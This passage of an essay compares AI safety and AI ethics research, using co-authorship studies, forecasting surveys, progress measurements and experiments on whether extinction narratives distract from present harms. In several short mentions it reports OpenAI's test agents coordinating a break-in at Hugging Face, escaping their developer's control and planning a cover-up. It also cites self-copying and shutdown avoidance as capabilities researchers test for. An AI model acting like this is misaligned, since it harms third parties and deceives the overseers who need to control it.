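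However, the size of such an effect matters as much as its existence. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% in a stable society and 12% in one destabilized by inequality. Even eliminating inequality would then remove only a sixth of the risk, so someone mainly worried about a takeover would probably do better to work directly on controlling AI. But if the chances were 1% and 12%, they should probably work on inequality. Neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh estimates these numbers, so a person can accept that the harms interact and still think that one of them deserves nearly all of their effort.

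Defending work on present harms as a way to prevent extinction also has a drawback. Whittaker objected to treating the troubles of vulnerable people as unimportant until they threaten everyone, and this defense comes close to doing that. A wrongful arrest deserves attention even if it has no effect on humanity's survival.

Specialists can work separately on problems that interact. Heart disease and kidney disease make each other worse, yet hospitals treat them in separate departments, and the patient does well as long as the doctors talk to each other. Kasirzadeh proposes something similar for AI, with central oversight of the most advanced systems and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. Bristow and colleagues suggest that a single institution could assign different concerns to different teams. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but concentrates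 its own work on the present and near future. They all want specialists who know what the others are doing, and none of them asks every individual to work on everything. Two studies of research papers suggest that AI researchers often don't know what other specialists are doing.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, but the meaning of this figure depends on how they counted the many researchers who work in both fields.

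They searched 102,329 conference papers with lists of keywords, then used a language model to narrow the results to 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. The safety list includes "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and the ethics list includes "hate speech." They called a paper "pure" if it matched keywords from only one list and "mixed" if it matched both. They classified authors the same way, pooling each author's papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 1,233 were purely safety, 1,003 were purely ethics, and 2,328 (51%) were mixed.

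Under Roytburg and Miller's own definitions, authors who focus exclusively on one field would have a figure of 100%, so the 83.1% can't describe collaborations between such authors, as they say it does. If a purely safety author and a purely ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count toward both of their scores and make at least one of them mixed, so pure authors could never collaborate across the divide.

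They don't explain how they counted mixed authors. But they report separate rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), and these fit the overall 83.1% almost exactly if every author belongs to one of two groups, so they probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. Two people who each study both hate speech and jailbreaking, but use slightly more of the safety keywords, would then count as a collaboration within safety.

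With two groups of roughly equal size, about half of all collaborations would stay inside one group even if people picked their co-authors at random. The actual figure, 83.1%, is well above half, so the separation is real, but it is less stark than it appears without that baseline.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. They write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the top 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network,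 however its members are labeled, so the 88.1% figure is little evidence about the divide between safety and ethics.

Their results on distance are similarly mixed. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% under random labels. They connect 23.6% of pairs in which both researchers work on safety, but only 15.0% of pairs in which both work on ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, although the order reverses for chains of three. Part of the apparent gap between the fields may be due to ethics researchers being less connected to one another.

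### Four ways to treat the other field

Co-authorship doesn't show whether researchers read or discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what is in the papers themselves, 1,775 from ethics and 1,780 from safety. They sorted the papers into four modes of engagement:

- Disengagement, in which a paper does not deal with the other field's positions (95.4% of papers).
- Compartmentalized coexistence, in which the two fields acknowledge each other but keep to separate agendas (72 papers).
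- Critical bridging, in which a paper faces the disagreements directly and looks for problems that both fields can work on (59 papers).
- Radical confrontation, in which a paper tries to discredit the other field (32 papers).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, sorted the papers. It read each one and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper engages with the other field and one for how far it integrates ideas from both. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. A bridging paper is high on both, and a disengaged paper is low on both. A confrontational paper is high only on engagement, and a coexisting paper is high only on integration.

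Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that it had first put in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not high. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures are a better guide to how reliably anyone can sort these papers, because the later scores were not independent of the model.

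A fair number of mistakes would barely change the headline figure, but they might change the small counts substantially. They checked 100 of the almost 3,400 papers classed as disengaged. If the model had wrongly classed 1% of that group as disengaged, the sample would contain only about one of the errors. Correcting them all would lower the 95.4% by one percentage point but increase the number of papers in the three rare modes by a fifth.

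A larger problem is that the engagement scores don't match the definition of disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest score if it never mentions the other field, which is true of 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. Researchers can only refuse to engage if they have considered engaging, and the scores can't show whether they did.

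Confrontation is rare in both fields, but more than four times as common in ethics (1.48% of papers) as in safety (0.34%). Some confrontational ethics papers argue that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers are more likely to attempt bridging (2.14% against 1.19%). These differences are statistically significant, but they come from only 26 confrontational papers in ethics and six in safety, so a modest number of sorting errors could change them.

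### Problems that fall between the fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also argue against a clean division of labor in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. Their argument doesn't depend on the counts. They think this division leaves some problems unaddressed by either group, leads each field to reinvent what the other already knows, and hides conflicts between safeguards.

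Efforts to stop language models from producing toxic speech can create such a conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, who reported that some of the methods bias a model's predictions against marginalized groups. For example, abusive text often names minorities, so a filter that removes likely abuse can also remove ordinary writing by and about them, which an engineer who measured only toxicity would not notice.

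Their other example is a 2021 proof by Ghazi and colleagues that it is harder to train a system to be both robust and private than to be only one of these. A robust system can't be fooled by small malicious changes to its input, and a private one does not reveal the data of the individuals it learned from. A team that works only on robustness may not notice how its methods weaken privacy.

These cases show that safeguards can conflict, but not how often, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for systematic studies to find out. Neither case involves superintelligence. The cases are good evidence that an engineer who makes today's models safer should talk to people who study discrimination and privacy, but much weaker evidence that someone who worries about extinction must also worry about wrongful arrests.

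The case that researchers are reinventing existing work rests on how much AI ethics and AI safety overlap. Both fields study why AI systems produce the outputs they do. They use some of the same methods, though ethics researchers often want explanations that would help people harmed by automated decisions, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system. Both have found that popular tests may not measure what people think they measure. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they test. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains "not."

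Papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss values and governance rather than engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones dealt with making systems robust against attack, but about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. So the two fields do very little joint work on technical safeguards, where conflicts like the one between robustness and privacy arise.

Another neglected question is whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together. Only six of the 163 papers in the three rare modes addressed it, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. Safety researchers study collusion between agents, and ethics researchers have warned that agents built from the same components may share the same weaknesses, so both fields had something to contribute.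 But the division between the fields did not necessarily cause the neglect, since some safety researchers were already studying collusion without help from ethics researchers.

### Whether the separation is unusual

Specialists in most fields work mainly with one another. Heart and kidney specialists, for example, presumably publish mostly within their own specialties, and few people would take that alone as a sign of a problem in medicine. Neither study compares AI safety and AI ethics with another pair of neighboring fields, so we can't tell whether 83.1% or 95.4% is unusually high. Roytburg and Miller's random labels can't replace such a comparison, because they show what would happen if a researcher's subject had no influence on the choice of co-authors, and it has some influence in every field.

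The figures also measure how separate the two fields are, not how much damage the separation does. Measuring the damage would require counting the safeguards that harmed people in ways the other field could have warned about, or the years one field spent rediscovering what the other already knew. Without such a count, the toxicity filters are better evidence against a strict division than either percentage.

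Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that separation has benefits. Communities that work independently preserve a diversity of approaches that a forced merger would dilute, which is close to Kitcher's reason for wanting chemists to work on rival theories. Coexistence can also help groups with very different philosophies form broad coalitions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think each of the four modes, not only bridging, may be appropriate in some circumstances. They claim only that some problems need both fields and that too few people are working on those problems.

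That claim fits with the case for dividing concern. If an additional person usually does more good on a neglected problem than on a crowded one, the interactions between AI risks are a promising area to work on, since bridging papers make up less than 2% of the total. Most people who audit police software, and most who study how to control a superintelligence, could continue their current work, as long as enough others study how the two problems affect each other and the specialists pay attention to what they find.

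## Can reasonable people differ about the risk?

Alexander says that people who worry about superintelligence and people who don't are both reasonable. Nurses and lawyers who have never looked into the subject are easy to excuse for not worrying, but some people who have looked into it closely still disagree with each other. Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, while Newport doubts that superintelligence is possible. If the evidence supports only one answer, at least one of them has misjudged it.

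### Whether evidence allows more than one answer

In philosophy, "uniqueness" is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude toward any claim. If uniqueness is true, two people with the same evidence about AI should give the same estimate of the danger. The opposite view, permissivism, is that the same evidence can sometimes support several attitudes.

Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). White imagined a trial in which the evidence allows a reasonable juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. A juror could then save time by swallowing a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. The evidence would permit the resulting belief, and studying the evidence could achieve no more than that. White thought this was absurd and concluded that the same evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

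Miriam Schoenfield answered in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people judge evidence by standards, such as how much proof to demand before believing something surprising. Reasonable people can have different standards, and each person regards their own as a good guide to the truth. A juror who studies the evidence reaches the verdict their standards support. The pill's verdict doesn't depend on those standards, so the juror has good reason to expect it to be right less often.

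Schoenfield's reply defends only people who apply their standards consistently. Someone who won't fear superintelligence without a demonstrated case, but accepts a forecast of mass unemployment on thin evidence, isn't following a strict standard. Neither is someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning on every subject except AI.

Uniqueness is also less harsh than it sounds. We don't usually call a competent doctor unreasonable for misdiagnosing a rare disease. Uniqueness also applies only to people who have the same evidence, and people judging AI risk often have different evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's statement that redactions left the published version without some of the findings that most influenced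 METR's conclusions about risk. An outsider who is less worried than METR's investigators may be responding correctly to what the public can see.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls gave a less technical account of why careful people disagree, naming the causes "burdens of judgment." The evidence on a hard question is often complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, and the concepts they use are vague in borderline cases. Their life experience also affects how they interpret evidence. Rawls mainly wanted to explain lasting disagreement about religion and morality, but these causes apply to AI too. An engineer who has watched models improve every few months and a historian who has read a century of failed prophecies will probably interpret the same graph differently.

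### Disagreeing with an equal

Rawls explains why disagreement persists, but he doesn't say how confident people should remain once they discover it. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. He thinks both should become less sure of their answers. On this view, people who are equally good at judging a question should move toward each other's opinions when they disagree, and in the strictest version they should give both opinions the same weight.

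A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann supports an even stronger claim. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that if rational people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things, their new estimates must still be identical if those estimates are common knowledge. This means that everyone knows the estimates, knows that the others know them, and so on. But the paper also reports doubts about applying the theorem to real disputes. People rarely start with the same probabilities, and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge.

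People who disagree about the risk of extinction can't check the answer the way two friends can check a bill with a calculator, so the best available test is to see what happens when they examine each other's reasons.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran such a test in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

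For eight weeks the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

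Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the problem, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- How long it would take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain.
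- How often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI.
- How well society would respond to the danger.

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups almost agreed about the risk over the next thousand years of either extinction or huge losses of population or well-being from AI. The concerned group put it at 40% and the skeptics at 30%.

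Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the dispute comes from broader worldviews. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They also put more trust than the skeptics did in theoretical arguments with several steps. Schoenfield would call this a difference in standards, and because of it, even people who have read the same papers are unlikely to make identical estimates. But a commenter on the summary asked whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on other subjects, and wrote that they may be special pleading if they don't.

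Both groups looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not strong cruxes. Another highly informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds, which suggests that participants judged the risk partly by what their peers thought.

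The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% shouldn't be taken as the normal range of opinion. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations like this one to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% none, and 41% said it was complicated.

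If the participants had regarded one another as equals and given both opinions the same weight, their estimates would have moved much further. But it isn't obvious which estimate they should have agreed on. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. A concerned participant could accept either figure and stay concerned, but the skeptics would have had to raise their estimate at least fourteenfold.

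Each side could refuse to change its view if it had good reason to think it was the better judge. One commenter on the summary excused the concerned side's long arguments, because predicting a break with the past takes more explaining than pointing out that it has never happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument for AI risk is wrong too. The reply added that people who fear AI may also be biased, since they are among the most important people in history if they are right.

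The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, using 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Short-term accuracy may not carry over to a question about 2100, but neither group can use this record to dismiss the other.

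### What forecasters and experts think now

The 2023 estimates predate most of the systems that people argue about today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents newer estimates, collected from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Participants answered it for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

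*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports the Automatic AI Risks Outlook's estimates for a disaster of about the same size. AI systems make the forecasts in this project. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, is involved in it and also helped organize the 2023 study.

| Source | Who made the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
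| Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Harford | AI forecasters | Under 0.5% | Under 5% | Not given |

These estimates include disasters short of extinction, such as one that killed a tenth of humanity and left more than seven billion people alive. But they are still substantial. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a large one happened.

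IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a wider survey, in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 categories of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, so an event could qualify while falling far short of human extinction.

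The panel is more useful as evidence that people who study AI risk for a living disagree about which part of it deserves the most attention. When they named their top three worries, no category got more than 26.8% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by concentration of power and disinformation. Dangerous capabilities in AI itself got 21.6%.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

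Harford notes that even Hinton, who thought Hubinger's estimate reasonable, said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of a 2024 essay. They argue that such figures "launder vague intuitions and fears" by making them look like measurements.

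They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. We can learn little from the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, which obey known physical laws, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which a skeptic has no obligation to share.

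Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to distrust precise figures, including low ones, but it does not show that the danger is small. If they are right, the evidence only loosely limits what a careful person can believe, and permissivism is most plausible when evidence is this weak. Their argument therefore supports the view that both Hubinger and the skeptics are reasonable.

They also conclude that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject." This is close to Rawls. On this view, whether reasonable people can differ about the risk affects what the state may do, as well as how people should treat each other. They still support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

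### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also give their own reasons for thinking the danger is lower than many insiders believe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish inventing a method, building applications with it, and getting people to adopt them, each of which happens at its own pace. A model that can read medical scans still has to become a product, and hospitals have to change how they work before patients benefit. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

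They describe the outcome they think is most typical and admit they can't be certain of it. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality.

Narayanan and Kapoor still care about the risk. In a July 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan listed existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and was glad that people were researching them. After Coxon's resignation, he and Kapoor complained in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that the public debate treated the warnings as either true or insincere. They think the warnings are sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety.

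They agree with safety researchers that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report, published just before COVID-19, estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for only $1–2 per person a year, but governments mostly didn't spend the money. They think cybersecurity is in even worse shape. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet, they called the wording somewhat exaggerated but thought the possibility deserved study.

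The gap between capability and adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform every workplace within two years, but it is less reassuring about loss of control. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in did not depend on hospitals or law firms adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies existing risks, and they would rather make society resilient than rely on aligning the models. Resilience may well be the best response to this kind of attack, but it depends on defenses improving about as fast as the agents do.

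### How fast AI is improving

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of its 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which now helps Anthropic's researchers write code and run experiments.

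If AI speeds up AI research, each advance could speed up the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in its full form AI systems would build their successors without human help. METR saw no significant bottleneck to stop the acceleration. But Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered that figure unreliable, and it is hard to reconcile with models improving only about twice as fast.

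Later that month OpenAI released data on its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. So pretraining, an important part of building models, is improving again after it had seemed to stall. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test data.

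Google's leaders have described its progress in different ways. In October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had said earlier that month that the company was starting on self-improvement. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu was crediting self-improvement for faster development at Google DeepMind, though he thought human oversight would remain essential. These statements are compatible, since AI can speed up research a good deal while people still direct it, but all three men have products to sell.

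Independent measurements mostly show acceleration too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures, starting around when developers introduced models that reason before they answer. The fourth, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady trend.

Marcus raised a different doubt in May 2026, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. A popular METR graph shows the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, but it counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. Marcus objected that the graph is little evidence of how reliable models are, or of what they can do outside software. The first objection is now somewhat weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used the stricter standard of 80% success. By that standard, the best model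 on 20 April could do tasks that take people an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### How much room is left for indifference

The speed of progress matters because experts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. Suppose someone accepts these figures and, for simplicity, assumes that one of the two scenarios must happen. If this person gives the rapid scenario a one-in-ten chance, the overall risk is 2.8%. Raising that chance to one in two more than doubles the risk, to 6%, even though the person's views about machines and human nature haven't changed.

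But the pace of progress can't settle the dispute. The skeptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI this century, and still put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. They doubted that such AI would turn on people and succeed in killing them all, and benchmark scores are little evidence about that. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant, because the skeptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would worry them in a way that theory did not. Agents that escape their developer's control and plan a cover-up are close to what the skeptics had in mind, so by their own standards they should be more worried now.

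Experts have changed their minds only a little. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the institute asked the same people twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and METR's report on Anthropic, so the next round should be more informative.

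A low estimate of the risk has become harder to defend if it rests on old facts. In 2021 a person could reasonably say that AI was nowhere near real reasoning, or that no system had ever escaped its developers. Acemoglu gave up the first claim when the evidence changed, but continued to worry mainly about jobs. Someone who still relies on these claims is judging the risk by five-year-old evidence, which is different from holding the evidence to a strict standard.

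Thinking that the risk is low is different from refusing to consider it. The skeptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the question and said what would change their minds, and many of them found even their own low estimates worryingly high. Narayanan and Kapoor have written about the question for years. Under permissivism, conclusions like theirs can be reasonable because they are responses to evidence. White and Schoenfield would agree that this defense isn't available to someone who calls the idea silly without looking at the arguments, since that person has not weighed any evidence.

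Most people have neither studied the question nor dismissed it. A nurse with no opinion on superintelligence has made no mistake about the evidence, and doesn't have to spend evenings forming one if people may choose whom to help. People who tell others what to think should meet a higher standard. Price's principle is that worse disasters need stronger grounds for dismissal, so a columnist who tells readers to stop worrying should have looked hard for reasons to worry. People who raise the alarm should likewise answer Narayanan and Kapoor's best arguments, and lower their estimates of the risk if AI agents go several more years without any escapes worse than those so far.

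## Does one worry reduce another in the public mind?

Even if fear of superintelligence is reasonable, it might make the public care less about present harms. After Alexander criticized Acemoglu in 2021, some readers defended Acemoglu on these grounds, reasoning that any public interest that goes to superintelligence is lost to unemployment or autonomous weapons. Alexander answered the next day on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*

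### Seven sentences that sound odd

Alexander thought that if this defense worked for AI, it should work for other subjects too. He wrote a series of parallel arguments, each telling people to worry about one thing instead of another:

- Police who fake evidence, instead of police brutality.
- New COVID variants in poor countries, instead of Republican obstruction in Congress.
- Smaller wars going on now, such as the one in Ethiopia, instead of nuclear war.
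- People dying of pneumonia today, instead of preparing for pandemics.
- Fossil fuel companies that lobby the government to ignore their abuses, instead of drug companies that do the same.
- Racism against Uighurs in China, instead of racism against Black Americans.
- Climate change, instead of sports and fashion.

He had almost never heard anyone argue like this, and he tried to work out why. People who campaign against police brutality benefit when others expose police faking evidence, because both make the public more suspicious of the police. Congress and COVID variants have so little in common that attention to one hardly affects the other, even though in theory they compete for newspaper space. The distraction argument would work only for two subjects similar enough to share an audience but not similar enough to help each other. The sentences about nuclear war and pandemics come closest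 to the case of AI, since they also set a large, speculative disaster against smaller harms that are already happening, but nobody tells opponents of nuclear weapons to think about Ethiopia instead.

Alexander then borrowed a model from economics, in which two concerns are complements if more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. Concerns can also be neutral, as with vineyards and space programs, which both use land and labor although nobody thinks that vineyards hold back space programs. Alexander thought closely related subjects were more likely to affect each other, though it is hard to predict whether they will help or hurt. He added sarcastically that Acemoglu could be right only if near-term and long-term AI risk were the only two substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe."

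This test is weak because a sentence that sounds odd shows only what people are willing to say, which may depend more on manners than on how worry works. Alexander recognized this problem and suggested that advocates of different causes may have an unspoken agreement not to attack one another's causes, which they break only when they consider the other cause worthless. Since superintelligence sounds like science fiction, critics may feel free to say things about it that they would never say about pandemics. If so, the lack of similar criticism of worry about pandemics would not show that worries never compete.

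People also make such arguments more often than Alexander allowed. Since the Apollo program, critics of space travel have said that governments should solve problems on Earth first. Alexander himself remembered an article whose writer wanted money for curing disabilities spent on helping disabled people instead. He thought this kind of argument made more sense for budgets than for attention.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader objected to Alexander's comparison of superintelligence with the future effects of climate change. The reader argued that today's warming clearly leads to more warming, whereas today's narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence. Alexander replied that learning programs were already becoming steadily more general, and repeated that research on near-term and long-term risks could be complementary. That may be true of research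 but not of public concern, since a better understanding of how AI systems fail could help with both problems even if newspaper readers had patience for only one.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument directly with three online experiments on a total of 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

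They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate harms and a third read five about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions:

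- Capability: how likely is it that AI will cause this, or be able to cause it?
- Likelihood: how likely is this to happen within the next ten years?
- Impact: how significant would it be if it happened?

In Study 1 (February 2024), Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans only about capability. They then realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 (May), they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3 (June), they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

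The existential headlines did make people take existential risk more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. This table shows what happened to them:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
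|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The values in the table include a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

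Six of the seven changes are increases, and only the rise in Study 1 clearly passes the threshold. People who had just read about extinction were, if anything, slightly more inclined to believe that AI could also cause everyday harm.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. It narrowly misses the threshold after the correction, but allowing for the longer scale, it is about two-thirds the size of the rise in belief in existential harm in Study 1. Such a fall is also plausible, since a biased loan decision may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

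Study 3 found a small rise instead of the fall seen in Study 2. The two results are 0.53 points apart, which is more than chance would usually produce, so differences in design may have contributed. Study 2 included Britons, and it showed each participant only one statement about each kind of risk, whereas Study 3 showed them all. Study 3 deserves more trust because it was larger and used more statements per participant. Still, a third attempt would be useful, because the fall is the one result that looks like what the critics predicted.

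Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. It is odd to rate a catastrophe no higher than misinformation or lost jobs, so the impact question may not have measured severity very well. Because the scale stops at ten, people who gave a serious harm a high rating had little room to rate a catastrophe higher.

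### What the headlines could not test

The participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey. Someone who hears about extinction every week for two years may react differently, because the fear wears off or slowly replaces other concerns. The experiments also took place in 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

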